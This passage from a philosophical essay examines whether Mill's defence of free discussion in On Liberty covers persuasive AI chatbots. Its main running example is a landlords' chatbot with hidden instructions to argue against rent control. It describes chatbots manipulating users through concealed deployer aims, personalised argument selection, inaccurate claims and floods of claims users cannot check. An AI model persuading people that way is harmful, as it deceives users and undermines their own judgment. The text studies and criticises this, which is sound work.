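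El-Sayed and colleagues list cherry-picking and fearmongering as persuasive mechanisms, but not a large volume of accurate information. They do say that arguments in a language or jargon the listener can't follow are manipulation disguised as rational persuasion. One could say the same of arguments the listener has no time to consider. But a book about housing makes far more than 37 claims, and nobody thinks that makes it manipulative. Readers can take a book at their own pace, but the tenant can also stop to think before she replies.

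The answer depends partly on whether people weigh the claims or are just impressed by their number, and the experiments have not settled this. If people are just impressed, they may give the case more weight than it deserves, which would be the kind of mistake Noggle describes.

**An argument chosen from a profile.** The chatbot may know that the tenant has to move in spring, and so tell her that rent caps can reduce the number of flats on offer. This reason is relevant to her, and she can think about it as carefully as she likes. El-Sayed and colleagues rank personalisation as the least risky of the mechanisms they consider. They regard fitting reasons to the listener as part of good argument, for example telling someone with a history of burnout why she should take a break from work. But they warn that personalisation can make manipulation more effective, since fearmongering may work better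 on someone prone to anxiety.

Susser and colleagues are more worried about what a profile can reveal. They describe a 2017 newspaper report that Facebook could detect when teenagers felt stressed, anxious or useless. Facebook said it had never used this information to target advertisements at them. A lender could use similar data to offer expensive loans to people desperate for money. Their test works well when a profile reveals a weakness that has nothing to do with the merits of the argument. The tenant's case is less clear, because her dread of searching for a flat makes her easier to persuade but also gives her a good reason to care about the supply of flats.

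Mitchell's worry about selecting arguments for each audience applies here too. His example is Peter, a politician who uses only honest arguments but shows each voter just the ones most likely to win that person over. Voters assume they have seen what Peter considers most important, so they get a false idea of what he stands for. The need to be brief doesn't justify this, because online campaigns repeat their messages so often that Peter could have used the same space to show everyone all his arguments. Brevity is an even weaker justification for a chatbot that writes hundreds of words at a time.

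The tests are least clear about the amount of information a chatbot gives, which seems to increase its persuasiveness much more than personalisation does. A chatbot could avoid lies, flattery and hidden selection and still persuade people mainly by giving them more true claims than they can assess.

### Would the person endorse it on reflection?

Jones and Bergen discuss a proposal that AI systems should help people reach conclusions they would endorse as their own, ideally ones that further reflection would not change. This proposal does not depend on a list of forbidden methods.

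The proposal allows for people who welcome being influenced. Sunstein's example is a smoker who desperately wants to quit and might benefit from manipulation. The proposal also gives developers an alternative to training chatbots on what keeps people using them. Jones and Bergen describe a study by Khambatta and colleagues of systems that recommend articles. When the researchers trained the systems on what people said they would ideally like to read, instead of what they said they actually preferred, people engaged less with the recommendations but were more likely to feel they had spent their time well.

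One problem with the test is that a person can endorse a conclusion without endorsing how she reached it. Suppose the tenant finds out about the landlords' hidden instruction, checks the evidence herself, and still opposes rent control. She endorses her opinion but may be angry about how the chatbot led her to it. If only the opinion counts, the association can say it did nothing wrong. To protect her judgment, the test would also have to require that she approve of the method.

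Jones and Bergen's more basic objection is that a chatbot usually can't wait for someone to reflect, so it would have to predict what she would endorse. It might then encourage her to act against her wishes because it predicts that doing so is in her long-term interest. Information about people's considered preferences is scarce and unreliable, so these predictions could often be wrong. The system would then undermine the autonomy it was meant to protect, like Alice, who thought she knew what was right for Bertha before Bertha had made up her mind.

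The system could also change the preferences it is trying to predict. If the chatbot persuades the tenant thoroughly enough, she will endorse her new opinion because the persuasion worked. Akhlaghi's question about Adam then applies to her too, since she might have rejected the influence beforehand but approve of it afterwards, and it is not obvious which judgment should count.

Asking people for their considered opinion would avoid some of this guesswork. Jones and Bergen suggest, for example, that a person could read all three articles a system might have recommended before judging how well it had served her. They also mention having people with different views or better information rate the conversation. These methods would work better for articles than for political opinions, because the tenant may never find out whether rent control would have helped her.

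The corrections in the conspiracy experiments came closer to testing whether people stand by a change of opinion after reflecting on it. On average, people did not stand by the change after they learned that the chatbot had misled them and saw its claims rebutted, though they could reconsider only because someone told them.

In many conversations, a chatbot could ask the tenant whether she wants a balanced summary or an argument for one side, and tell her who wrote its instructions. It would then not need to predict anything. This would answer much of Jones and Bergen's objection, because she would decide for herself what kind of influence to accept. But it would not help her with the landlords' chatbot unless the association was willing to reveal the instructions it had given.

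## What did Mill assume about the people who listen?

A chatbot that asks the tenant what kind of argument she wants lets her decide what she hears. Mill thought most people judged most questions badly, and his defence of free discussion in *On Liberty* takes this into account, though he is often remembered as trusting adults to make choices like hers and to see through bad arguments.

He begins in chapter 1 with what he calls "one very simple principle", now known as the harm principle. It holds that society may force an adult to act against their will only to prevent harm to others, not for the adult's own good. If a man is ruining his health, his neighbours may argue with him, plead with him and try to persuade him, but they may not compel or punish him. The principle limits public opinion as well as the law, because Mill thought social pressure could be even harder to escape than legal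 penalties.

Mill therefore introduces persuasion as the respectful alternative to force. Chapter 1 contains only a hint that persuasion might itself wrong someone, where he says that people should be free to do things that affect others only with their "free, voluntary, and undeceived consent".

### Four arguments for free discussion

The harm principle does not obviously protect speech, since speech can harm others. Mill admits that publishing an opinion concerns other people, but he considers this freedom almost as important as freedom of thought and inseparable from it in practice. He defends both in chapter 2. Suppose nearly everyone in a city believes that rent control helps tenants, and the council wants to stop people from denying it. Mill would give four arguments against the council:

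1. The critics may be right. By silencing them, the council assumes that it cannot be mistaken.
2. The critics may be partly right. Mill thought this was the commonest case, with each side holding some of the truth.
3. Even if the council is completely right, people who never hear its view challenged will hold it as a prejudice, without understanding the reasons for it.
4. In time they may forget what the view means, and repeat it without letting it affect what they do.

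One objection to the first argument is that governments raise taxes and fight wars without claiming to be infallible, because they always have to act on judgments that could be wrong, and that they can ban harmful opinions on the same basis. Mill replies that acting on an opinion that has survived every attempt to refute it is very different from forbidding the attempts. The council may cap rents, but it may not silence its critics, because their freedom to contradict it gives it reason to trust its own view. A person can feel certain without assuming infallibility in Mill's sense, which is deciding a question for other people without letting them hear the other side.

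All four arguments are about what listeners gain. Mill says the special evil of censorship is that it robs everyone besides the speaker, and most of all the people who disagree with the silenced opinion. If it injured only the speaker, he says, it would matter how many speakers were silenced.

Mill also rests his case on the long-term interests of human beings rather than on any abstract right to speak, so facts about listeners could count against it. Turner (2021) makes this point in his *Introduction* to a set of articles on Mill and free speech, writing that it would be an important finding for Mill if free discussion sometimes hindered people from learning from one another.

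### Why "thought and discussion" and not all speech?

The freedom Mill defends in chapter 2 does not cover everything people say, although he calls it absolute. At the start of chapter 3, Mill says nobody should interfere with the opinion that corn-dealers starve the poor when it circulates in the press, but someone who shouts it to an angry mob outside a corn-dealer's house may deserve punishment.

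Blasi (2024), in *Is John Stuart Mill's On Liberty Obsolete?*, thinks Mill treats the two cases differently because the newspaper article is meant to give readers a claim to think about, while the speech to the mob is meant to set off an attack. Blasi doubts that Mill's reason was that the speech is more dangerous, because Mill never considers that a newspaper reaches far more people than a man in the street and might do corn-dealers more harm in the end.

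Macleod (2021), in *Truth, Discussion, and Free Speech in On Liberty II*, reaches a similar view from the structure of Mill's argument. Mill considers opinions that are true, false and partly true, and then concludes that all discussion should be free. This conclusion follows only if those three cases cover everything he means by discussion. Macleod infers that discussion means stating and considering claims that can be true or false. Questions and satirical cartoons can count as discussion because they help people think about such claims. Burning a flag or playing a symphony does not count, although Mill's defence of individuality in chapter 3 gives them weaker protection.

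Blasi and Macleod disagree about how absolute Mill's freedom of discussion is. Blasi thinks Mill considered discussion so valuable as a whole that nobody needs to weigh the benefits and harms of each opinion. Macleod compares Mill's rule to the rules of medicine, which cover how to achieve health but not what to do when health conflicts with something else. On his reading, free discussion is the way to reach knowledge, but other goals may occasionally matter more. Mill's language in *On Liberty* supports Blasi's reading, but his other writings give Macleod's some support. Turner notes that in 1834 Mill wanted the law to restrict even true attacks on someone's private conduct, and that in 1869 he accepted limits on speech for the sake of public peace and decency.

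It is also unclear whether manipulative speech counts as discussion. Turner thinks chapter 2 alone doesn't show that Mill meant to protect it. Blasi excludes disinformation, and a passage in chapter 4 supports him. In it, Mill lists duplicity and taking unfair advantage of people among the acts that deserve condemnation and, in grave cases, punishment.

Blasi finds it harder to exclude "flooding", which means drowning out opponents with the number of messages, because each message may be a real contribution to discussion. He thinks the only effective remedy consistent with Mill may be for audiences to resist being swayed by quantity. That places a heavy burden on listeners, and Mill did not have a high opinion of their abilities.

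### Ninety-nine people in a hundred

In chapter 1, Mill says his principle applies only once people can be "improved by free and equal discussion". But in chapter 2 he writes that on any matter that isn't self-evident, ninety-nine people in a hundred are "totally incapable of judging of it", and the hundredth is capable only by comparison. He also says that ninety-nine in a hundred educated people have never put themselves in the position of those who disagree with them, even if they can argue fluently for their own side.

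Mill thought that people judge badly but that their errors are "corrigible", meaning that people can correct them through discussion and experience. Experience alone is not enough, because people need discussion to interpret it. He thinks this ability to correct errors explains why human opinions are, on the whole, as sensible as they are. It also means that people should rely on human judgment only when the means of correcting it are always available.

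Suppose a newspaper tells a hundred readers that a rent cap reduced the number of flats on offer by 15%. One reader notices that the figure includes flats that were only closed for repairs. The other ninety-nine would not have noticed this themselves, but many of them can understand it once she explains it. If nobody is allowed to contradict the newspaper, or if she never sees the article, the others will stay misinformed.

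Mill does not distinguish between finding a mistake and understanding someone else's correction. But he needs some distinction like this, because people who could do neither would gain nothing from hearing the other side.

Mill imagines an opponent who says that ordinary people don't need to follow every argument, as long as somebody qualified can answer the objections. He replies that the experts would still need free discussion, because they can't answer objections that nobody is allowed to raise. So his case still holds if most people defer to authority, but it is weaker, because people who defer without hearing the arguments miss the understanding he promises them in his third and fourth arguments.

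Correction can also take a long time. Mill calls the idea that truth always triumphs over persecution a "pleasant falsehood", and says that rulers put down the Reformation at least twenty times before Luther. He thinks people are often as zealous for error as for truth, and that the advantage of a true opinion is that people will usually keep rediscovering it until it appears at a time when it can survive. This gives no reason to expect a true claim to beat a false one in a single conversation.

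Mill admits that free discussion often makes committed partisans worse, because they reject a truth more violently when it comes from an opponent. He thinks it mainly benefits "the calmer and more disinterested bystander". If a landlord and a tenants' organiser argue at a public meeting, both may go home more stubborn, while a neighbour with no stake learns something from each.

The neighbour learns because she hears both sides. Mill thinks very few people can judge fairly between two sides when they hear an advocate for only one. He fears the quiet suppression of one half-truth more than a violent quarrel between two, because there is always hope when people have to listen to both sides.

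Mill assumes fairly little about the listener's ability but a lot about her surroundings. Someone has to argue the other side, she has to hear it, and there has to be enough time for mistakes to come to light.

Mill also thinks that discussion makes people better at judging. In chapter 3 he compares mental powers to muscles, which grow stronger only with use. In chapter 2 he says that ordinary people need freedom of thought at least as much as great thinkers do, because they can't develop their full mental abilities without it. If someone wanted to restrict discussion until the public could handle it, he could reply that people who never hear bad arguments get no practice in answering them. But this reply works only if hearing arguments improves people's judgment, and someone who hears a hundred one-sided cases may just get used to agreeing.

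Mill was gloomier about this in 1836, when he complained, in a passage Blasi quotes, that people read too much, and too quickly, to read well. He said the public had become like a lazy man who is influenced most by whoever speaks most often, wisely or not. Blasi thinks Mill's later defence of discussion shows his faith that societies can adapt. But *On Liberty* contains no specific remedy for the problem, so Mill may never have solved it.

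### Earnest advocates and fair ones

In chapter 2, Mill also says that people should hear opposing arguments from those who believe them, "defend them in earnest" and try as hard as they can. Hearing them from one's own teachers, who add their refutations, isn't enough. A tenant who learns the case against rent control from her tenants' union will probably get a weaker version than a landlord would give her.

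Mill thinks a listener should hear an argument from someone who believes it, because she needs to meet it in its most persuasive form and a believer will usually have worked hardest on it. This suggests that he values belief mainly for the effort it produces. If an important truth has no opponents, he says, people should invent some and give them the best arguments that "the most skilful devil's advocate" could think of. (The devil's advocate was the Catholic official who argued against making someone a saint.) He regrets that modern education has no equivalent of Socrates' questioning or the formal debates of medieval universities, which forced students to defend their views. Still, he regards such exercises as a substitute for real opponents, and thinks people should thank real opponents for saving them the trouble.

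People can believe what they say and still argue unfairly. Mill ends chapter 2 with "the real morality of public discussion". He says the gravest offences are to use misleading arguments, hide facts, misstate the question or misrepresent an opponent's opinion. He praises people who describe their opponents' views honestly and leave out nothing that counts in those opponents' favour.

He wants public opinion to enforce this morality and the law to stay out of it. People so often mislead others in good faith, he says, that we can rarely prove them morally guilty. Insults are easier to identify, but he notices that people usually want to restrain them only when the targets hold the prevailing opinion. Abuse does more damage to unpopular minorities, who have to speak with great moderation to get a hearing. Even so, he doesn't want the law to restrain either side. He thinks the public should judge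 speakers by how they argue and not assume they are dishonest because of the side they take.

This requires listeners who can tell when someone is arguing unfairly. They may recognise an insult by themselves, but a missing fact is much harder to notice, and they usually learn of it from an opponent. Like the correction of errors, the morality of discussion therefore depends on somebody on the other side being able to hear the speaker and reply.

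### Who decides who is capable?

In chapter 1, Mill excludes two groups from his principle. One is children below an age set by law, who need protection from their own actions. The other is whole peoples he considers "backward" and compares to children. He calls despotism a legitimate way to govern "barbarians", provided the ruler aims to improve them and succeeds.

This exclusion had practical consequences. Mill worked for the East India Company, which governed much of India on Britain's behalf. Adkins reports in *Speaking Into the Air* that in 1852 Mill described Indians as not yet ripe for representative government. He blamed this on defects of character, which he thought came from their circumstances, not their nature. But the British decided what counted as improvement, and they set no date by which Indians would govern themselves. Adkins also cites a historian's finding that Mill dismissed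 the uprisings of 1857 as the work of discontented soldiers and gullible peasants. A ruler who thought this way could treat people's resistance to his rule as more evidence that they were unfit to judge it.

Mill's own arguments count against him here. A ruler who declares a people incapable of discussion decides a question for them without hearing their side, which is what Mill means by assuming infallibility. The exclusion can't rest on individual ability, since he thought ninety-nine Europeans in a hundred were also unable to judge difficult questions. He would say it rests on whether a society has reached the stage at which persuasion can guide its members. But he asserts that the nations he is concerned with reached that stage long ago, and gives no test by which others could show that they had reached it too.

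He is more cautious in chapter 4, where he discusses Mormon polygamy, which he strongly disliked. Some writers wanted to suppress it by force. Mill replies that he isn't aware that "any community has a right to force another to be civilised", and tells the critics to send missionaries instead. This is hard to reconcile with British rule in India, where the rulers had also come from outside.

Adkins argues that Mill never seriously changed his mind about India because nobody pushed him to, and his information came mostly from colonial officials. During the Irish famine of the 1840s, Mill wrote about the Irish much as he wrote about Indians, as people who lacked self-discipline and needed English management. After he became friends with the Irish economist John Elliott Cairnes, he began to praise Irish industry and criticise the conceit of British rulers. Harriet Taylor, whom he later married,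 similarly pushed him towards a fuller belief in women's equality.

Adkins's explanation fits Mill's own theory well. Mill corrected his mistakes about people when someone who knew better could argue with him, and kept them when he heard from only one side. But three examples can't establish why he changed his mind, and his job at the East India Company gave him another reason not to question its rule.

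Mill, when writing about his own country, was suspicious of anyone who claimed the power to declare adults incapable. In a footnote to chapter 3 he attacks trials in which courts found people unfit to manage their affairs, often because of little more than unusual habits. In chapter 4 he argues that if some adults seem no better able to govern themselves than children and can't respond to reason, society has itself to blame, because it had their whole childhood to educate them. In chapter 5 he opposes limiting the number of pubs to keep workers from temptation, because this would treat them as "children or savages".

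Mill does let the state test what people know. In chapter 5 he proposes compulsory examinations for children and voluntary ones at higher levels, with certificates for those who pass. But on disputed subjects such as politics and religion, the examiners should ask only what others have believed and on what grounds. The certificates should bring no legal advantage, only whatever respect other people give them. He thought it too dangerous to let governments keep people out of a profession for supposedly knowing too little.

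Mill's exclusion of children is easier to defend than his exclusion of colonised peoples. An age limit is crude, since some sixteen-year-olds reason better than their parents, but it applies to everyone, ends on a known date, and doesn't require anyone to assess a person's reasoning. In India, the people who judged whether the population was ready for freedom would lose power if it was. Some people can't weigh what they hear, but this history is a good reason not to let anyone with a stake in the decision determine who they are.

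### Warnings, and advisers who profit

Even a capable adult can be briefly unable to judge. In chapter 5, Mill imagines a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, an official may pull him back, since he doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky, the official should warn him and let him choose. Mill makes an exception for children and for anyone who is delirious or too excited or absorbed to think properly. The exception applies to an adult only while he is in such a state.

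He treats poison in a similar way. The law may require a label warning that the product is dangerous, because the buyer "cannot wish not to know" this. But it should not ban poisons that have legitimate uses, since a ban would mainly infringe the buyer's liberty, not the seller's. Mill also objects to requiring a doctor's certificate for every sale, which would make poison expensive and sometimes impossible to get. He would instead let the law require sellers to record the buyer's name, the quantity and the stated purpose, so that a poisoner could not easily escape detection.

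A poison label helps buyers judge for themselves, but only if they read it and it is accurate. Chemists can settle whether a substance is poisonous, but an official who labelled opinions as dangerous would have to decide the questions Mill wants to leave open. Such a label would still be much milder than a ban, because people could ignore it.

In chapter 5, Mill also argues that if people may do something, others must generally be free to advise them to do it. He becomes unsure when the adviser makes a living by encouraging what society considers an evil. His main example is the owner of a gambling-house.

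In the owner's defence, Mill says that making money from an otherwise permitted activity can't make it a crime. If people may gamble, and others may try to talk them out of it, someone should be equally free to talk them into it. Against the owner, he says that even if it is only open to dispute whether gambling is bad, the state might reasonably try to keep away persuaders who can't be impartial, so that people choose, wisely or foolishly, "on their own prompting".

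Mill sees considerable force in the case against the owner, but he refuses to decide whether it justifies punishing him while the gambler goes free. He is firmer about people who sell alcohol. He calls their interest in encouraging drunkenness "a real evil" and says it justifies restrictions that would otherwise violate liberty, though not a ban on their trade.

This passage is about encouraging people to gamble or drink, and Mill does not apply it to political opinions. He never suggests that a newspaper should lose its freedom because it makes a profit. But the passage shows that he saw a possible problem with persuasion even when the listener is a capable adult. The argument against the gambling-house owner requires only that his customers' choices would be more their own if nobody with money at stake were trying to influence them, not that the customers are unable to reason.

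## Does Mill's argument cover machines that argue?

Mill expected most listeners to judge badly and relied on opponents, bystanders and time to correct them. A private conversation with a chatbot makes it easier than ever to hear the other side of an argument, but nobody else hears what the chatbot says. Mill's argument therefore covers chatbots fairly well when the user decides which side to hear, but poorly when somebody else has decided for her without telling her.

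A fair test of chatbots is whether the things Mill relied on are harder to find in a conversation with one than they were in a newspaper or on the doorstep. Comparing chatbots with an ideal debate would be unfair, because newspapers have always taken sides, and someone who reads only one hears only one side.

### Opponents and bystanders

If the tenant asks a chatbot for the case against rent control, she can get the reply by typing one more sentence, whereas a newspaper reader had to buy a rival paper. So if she knows she has heard only one side, Mill's demand for an opposing side is easier to meet than it was in his day. But if she mistakes a one-sided answer for a balanced one, she has no reason to ask for more. And if she asks the landlords' chatbot for the tenants' case, its instructions may lead it to give her a weak version. Mill made the same complaint about people who learn their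 opponents' arguments from their own teachers.

Human propaganda also fails this test for anyone who sees nothing else. But a newspaper's opponents can read it and publish an answer, while a tenants' union can't answer an argument that a chatbot makes in private conversations the union never sees.

Mill estimated that only one person in a hundred can judge a difficult question. If 10,000 people read a false claim in a newspaper and 100 of them notice the mistake, a published letter from any one of the 100 could correct the other 9,900. If 10,000 people hear the claim in separate conversations with a chatbot, the same 100 may notice, but each corrects only her own belief. Any of them could still write to the newspaper, but the others might not realise that their own chatbot had told them the same thing in different words.

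*The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (Koralus, 2025) makes a similar point about warning labels on sugary drinks. If an AI system shows the label to one person and not to another, they have no shared experience from which to start a political argument about the policy. If it treats everyone differently, they may share only a general notice that their AI "may contain nudges in the public interest". Koralus thinks such a notice would give people about as much control as website cookie banners do.

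Mill's calm bystander, who learns by watching two partisans argue, is also missing from a private conversation with a chatbot. A canvasser on a doorstep has no audience either, but a chatbot can hold far more conversations. The canvassers in the 2026 comparison with AI had typically held about 10,000 in their careers. A chatbot that has one conversation a week with each of 100 million people holds about that many every minute.

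Mill thought public argument made committed partisans worse. Privacy may help them, because someone alone with a chatbot has no allies to let down by changing her mind. In experiments, conversations with chatbots did weaken many people's belief in conspiracy theories, but the experiments didn't compare private conversations with public ones, so they can't show that privacy helped.

### Belief and time

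Many philosophers think chatbots have no beliefs. If so, chatbots fail Mill's condition that advocates believe what they argue. But if belief matters mainly because it makes advocates try harder, a chatbot that out-argues champion debaters still supplies the strong case Mill wanted. People could also fail the condition before chatbots existed, since barristers and advertising copywriters argue for things they may not believe.

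A chatbot still differs from a sincere advocate, such as a landlord who opposes rent control and will not secretly argue against it badly. A deployer can tell the chatbot to present a weakened case for one side, and a user who has never met the argument before would probably not notice.

The listener also needs time to reply. A chatbot gives her more of it than a newspaper, which she can't question, or a canvasser, who won't wait on the doorstep while she looks something up. She can ask the chatbot for its source and come back a week later with an objection. But people may not use this time. The typical conversation in the 2026 experiments was short, and the AI's long replies arrived almost at once.

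Mill's argument also depends on a longer span of time, in which people can rediscover a truth that others had suppressed. Most of the AI's effect on opinions had faded ten months later, but this doesn't show that people had corrected any errors. People drift back towards their old opinion whether it was right or wrong, and the follow-up didn't test whether anyone had found a mistake in what the AI told them.

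### McKenna's four arguments

Mill also assumed that arguments would come from many independent people. McKenna's main worry about persuasive AI is that this condition would be lost. He reaches this worry through four arguments, and he deliberately considers a favourable case, in which the chatbot gives real reasons and the people who run it want others to accept the conclusion because of those reasons.

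McKenna rejects the first argument, that beliefs people form by listening to AI are irrational, or at least less rational than they would otherwise be. If someone hears a chatbot's good arguments for lower taxes on the rich, thinks about them and becomes less sure that those taxes should rise, she has responded to evidence. One might object that people usually have to judge factual claims by their source. McKenna replies that people also lie and make mistakes, and he sees no reason to think AI is much less reliable in general. A chatbot is a worse guide to the fall of the Gaddafi regime in Libya than a well-informed friend, but a better one than an ill-informed friend.

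McKenna calls the second argument "Millian", after Mill's claim that someone who knows only their own side of a case knows little even of that. He finds this too demanding as a rule for individuals, but he agrees that something has gone badly wrong if nobody in a society can explain the reasons for its views. AI might cause this if everyone read only its summaries and not the material behind them. McKenna accepts that getting a usable digest in a couple of minutes massively changes how people relate to knowledge. But he thinks the argument looks alarmist until someone explains, step by step, why people would stop examining information for themselves.

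The third argument compares chatbots to the Sophists, teachers in ancient Greece who sold skill in argument and who, at least by reputation, would build a case for any conclusion. Human persuaders have something at stake, since they either believe what they say or need to look as if they do. A chatbot has nothing at stake and will argue that eating meat is wrong or that it is fine, depending on the request. McKenna likens this to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, speech produced without regard for its truth. McKenna doesn't think the lack of a stake is always bad, because having one often tempts people to lie. He is concerned about how much of this sophistry AI makes possible.

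To explain why, he describes a "marketplace of arguments", meaning the stock of arguments people draw on when discussing public questions. Newspapers, universities and think tanks supply many of them. People can think well about a question such as rent control only if the market offers a fair sample, with the main arguments on every side and the weaker ones in proportion. Producing arguments used to take a lot of time, which limited how much any one group could contribute. A company with a leading AI model can produce huge numbers of them in minutes, and very few companies can afford to build such a model. Those companies could therefore determine the balance of arguments on any question, even if they meant well.

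McKenna worries more about a few companies supplying most of the arguments people encounter than about AI's persuasive power, because the first doesn't require AI to be especially persuasive. If nine in ten arguments come from those companies, they have a great deal of influence even if each argument is no better than a columnist's.

McKenna accepts the last argument, which is political. Suppose everyone agreed that AI persuasion was acceptable when the conclusion was true, the reasoning was valid, people heard a balance of arguments and the persuader meant well. They would still disagree about whether a particular case met these conditions. McKenna imagines health officials who use chatbots to raise vaccination rates above 95%. Someone who thinks the vaccine does more harm than good will see this as a misuse of the technology and may campaign against it. Rules for AI persuasion would then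 add a new dispute without settling the original one.

McKenna wrote when AI seemed about as persuasive as people. The 2026 results strengthen his marketplace argument, because the arguments a few companies would supply would also be more persuasive. But they complicate his view that the quantity of AI arguments matters more than their quality. Chatbots seem to persuade largely by fitting more claims into a conversation, so quantity is part of what makes each conversation effective. The political argument does not depend on how persuasive AI is.

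McKenna's reply to the first argument now looks weaker. The most persuasive chatbots made many inaccurate claims in the 2025 experiments, and listeners in the later ones hardly noticed inaccuracy. McKenna can answer that he was discussing honest arguments, but the tenant has to decide how far to trust a chatbot before she knows whether its arguments are honest.

Training for persuasion can make a small open model as persuasive as a much larger commercial one, which is also evidence against his picture of the market. If a tenants' union can have its own persuasive chatbot, a few companies may not control the supply of arguments. But the union would still need people to talk to its chatbot. Few voters replied when one American campaign had chatbots text them, whereas people go to the leading chatbots by choice. The companies' advantage may therefore come more from their audience than from the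 cost of building a model. Newspaper owners had a similar advantage, though rivals could see what each paper printed.

### Is *On Liberty* obsolete?

Blasi concludes that it is not. He accepts that digital technology has made Mill's hopes harder to fulfil. Speakers have to compete for attention at a pace that encourages exaggeration, and the companies that decide what people see online profit from clicks. Publishers wanted profits too, but he thinks this conflicted less with helping readers understand.

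Blasi thinks a critic who calls Mill's argument obsolete would have to show that free discussion has become less valuable to society. Evidence of greater harm is not enough, because Blasi sees gains as well as losses. New voices can find large audiences, information is much easier to look up, and constant change makes people less likely to follow custom blindly.

Mill's argument can withstand evidence that marketing and manipulation now shape people's opinions because it rests on the consequences of free discussion. The loss of independence counts as a harm, but free discussion can still do more good than harm overall. The same evidence would have undermined an argument that rested on the independence of each person's opinions. Blasi adds that an open mind may be harder to keep today, but that this makes it more important.

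Blasi also thinks Mill was right to worry about private as well as state power over discussion. An AI company has this kind of private power when it decides which opinions its chatbot will defend.

Blasi's 2024 essay is mainly about speech that circulates online. A misleading post may reach a million people, but some of them can reply where the others will see it. His confidence in society's ability to correct itself is harder to apply to a million private conversations. Even if Mill's argument holds for the internet, it may fit chatbots badly.

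### Are listeners responsible for what they believe?

Mill's defence depends on what discussion achieves. In 1972 the philosopher T. M. Scanlon offered a defence that evidence about listeners' mistakes could not undermine. *Expression, Tolerance, and Autonomy* (Godfrey-Smith, 2026) sets out Scanlon's argument and defends part of it.

Scanlon called his rule the "Millian principle". It says that two kinds of harm can never help to justify a legal restriction on expression:

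- the harm people suffer by coming to hold false beliefs because of what someone expressed;
- the harm that results when people act on what they heard, if the expression contributed only by leading them to think the act worth doing.

Suppose the landlords' chatbot persuades the tenant that rent control always causes shortages, and she votes against it. Her false belief is a harm of the first kind, and any rent increase that results from the vote is a harm of the second. Under Scanlon's principle, the state can't cite either as a reason to restrict what the chatbot tells her. It could still restrict a recipe for home-made nerve gas, because a recipe gives people the means to do harm without arguing that they should.

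T. M. Scanlon based his reasoning on Kant's moral philosophy. People who regard themselves as autonomous, he argued, see themselves as sovereign in deciding what to believe. They know that they will make mistakes and will always lack some of the information they need. Even so, they could not let the state restrict what others may tell them on the ground that they might reach the wrong conclusion. Because this argument rests on the audience's autonomy, it seems to apply even if the speaker is a machine with no beliefs of its own.

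Scanlon gave up much of this view within a decade. One problem was that it seemed to rule out laws against deceptive advertising, which work by preventing false beliefs. Scanlon (2011), in *Why Not Base Free Speech on Autonomy or Democracy?*, describes his appeal to autonomy as a mistake and "implausibly broad". One of his headings is "Can we please stop talking about autonomy?" He complains that the word sometimes means the ability to decide well, sometimes freedom from interference, and sometimes responsibility for one's own beliefs.

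He still accepts the principle for public discourse, but now bases his defense on what people need. People have an important interest in making up their own minds about politics, and a government with the power to suppress "false" political opinions would threaten that interest. Laws against false advertising don't threaten it and may even promote it.

This revision matters a great deal for chatbots. On the 1972 view, it was irrelevant whether the tenant could tell a true claim from an invented one, but on the later view we have to ask how a particular rule would affect her ability to decide. A rule against inventing statistics might help her, while a rule that let ministers choose which housing policies a chatbot could defend would be the threat Scanlon had in mind. He also says that audiences have an interest in freedom from "noise", which can conflict with speakers' interest in being heard.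 Someone who receives more claims than she can check may be less able to decide, even though she has more information.

Godfrey-Smith wants to keep more of the original idea. He thinks making up one's mind deserves special protection, against institutions and social norms as well as the state, and that this view doesn't require Kant's theory of agency. Critics, including Scanlon himself, have asked why society should accept unlimited harm of this one kind when it weighs harms against benefits everywhere else. Godfrey-Smith admits that this is hard to answer. He resists such weighing partly by temperament and partly because he distrusts the people who would do it.

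He concedes that he might have to accept a ban on deliberate disinformation if there were a reliable way to detect bad faith, because deliberate deception destroys the trust that makes discussion worth protecting. In practice he rejects such a ban, since insincerity is hard to detect in politics and the people who would judge it often have interests of their own. But a deployer who wants a chatbot to hide its aim has to write the instruction down, which is better evidence than anyone usually has about a politician. Even then, the instruction would prove only the concealment, because the landlords' association may sincerely believe that rent control is harmful.

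### A tireless opponent

Mill regretted that modern education lacked a skilful opponent or a questioner like Socrates. Chatbots can now play either role for anyone who asks. The tenant can hear the best case against her opinion at midnight and raise the same objection five times without facing an angry landlord. Very few people had anything comparable in 1859.

Mill's argument about infallibility seems to count against preventing chatbots from arguing for views their developers reject. Suppose a developer is sure that rent control works and trains its chatbot never to argue otherwise. The developer has then settled the question for its users without letting them hear the other side from the chatbot.

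One could reply that the opinion is still available in books and newspapers and from any landlord. Mill opposed silencing people, but he never said that every speaker must be willing to argue every case. This reply is good when one chatbot among many declines, but it weakens as people take more of their questions to a few chatbots that all decline the same things. Mill also wanted people to judge speakers by how they argue, not by which side they take, so a rule against inventing facts fits his view much better than a rule against arguing for certain conclusions.

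Koralus also wants AI to take up Socrates' role. He contrasts this with rhetoric, which changes people's views for some practical purpose, whether or not this helps them find the truth. For example, a philosophy tutor might ask people who think knowledge is justified true belief about someone who looks at a broken watch that happens to show the right time. Most decide that this person doesn't know the time, and so they revise their view. Koralus says the new view is their own, even though the question came from someone else. He thinks AI should help people reach judgments they would still hold after considering the questions that matter in a subject, and let them answer those questions themselves.

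Koralus fears that AI will instead become a centralised form of rhetoric. He starts from nudges, which make one option more likely without removing the others, as when an employer enrols staff in a pension plan unless they opt out. Governments could nudge people only now and then, but an AI adviser could do it in almost every decision, following priorities that some central body had set. Koralus thinks people would then learn less from experience, because the system would already have ruled out the options that ranked low under its model of the world. He thinks science and markets work well because many people try different things and respond to the results. He values this ability to adapt more than any particular correct answer, much as Mill valued the ability to correct errors.

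Koralus accepts, however, that a tutor's own opinion will guide which questions it asks. A chatbot that asked the tenant only about the supply of flats, and never about evictions, could lead her to a conclusion without asserting anything. Koralus answers that the system must seek the truth, and that people should control their own assistants and be free to choose among competing ones. This would help with McKenna's worry about a few dominant suppliers. But Koralus also wants these conversations to be extremely private, so it would still be hard for anyone to notice if a million tutors were making the same mistake.

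In *Liberal AI*, Sunstein (2026) is more hopeful about guidance. He proposes "Choice Engines", AI systems that would help people overcome missing information and biases while leaving them free to choose. He presents them as compatible with the liberalism of Mill and the economist Friedrich Hayek, who both defended freedom of choice partly by appealing to what individuals know. He warns that self-interested or badly informed people could control such systems and use them to manipulate others, and he wants legal safeguards. His proposal concerns steering choices, so it applies to political argument only by analogy.

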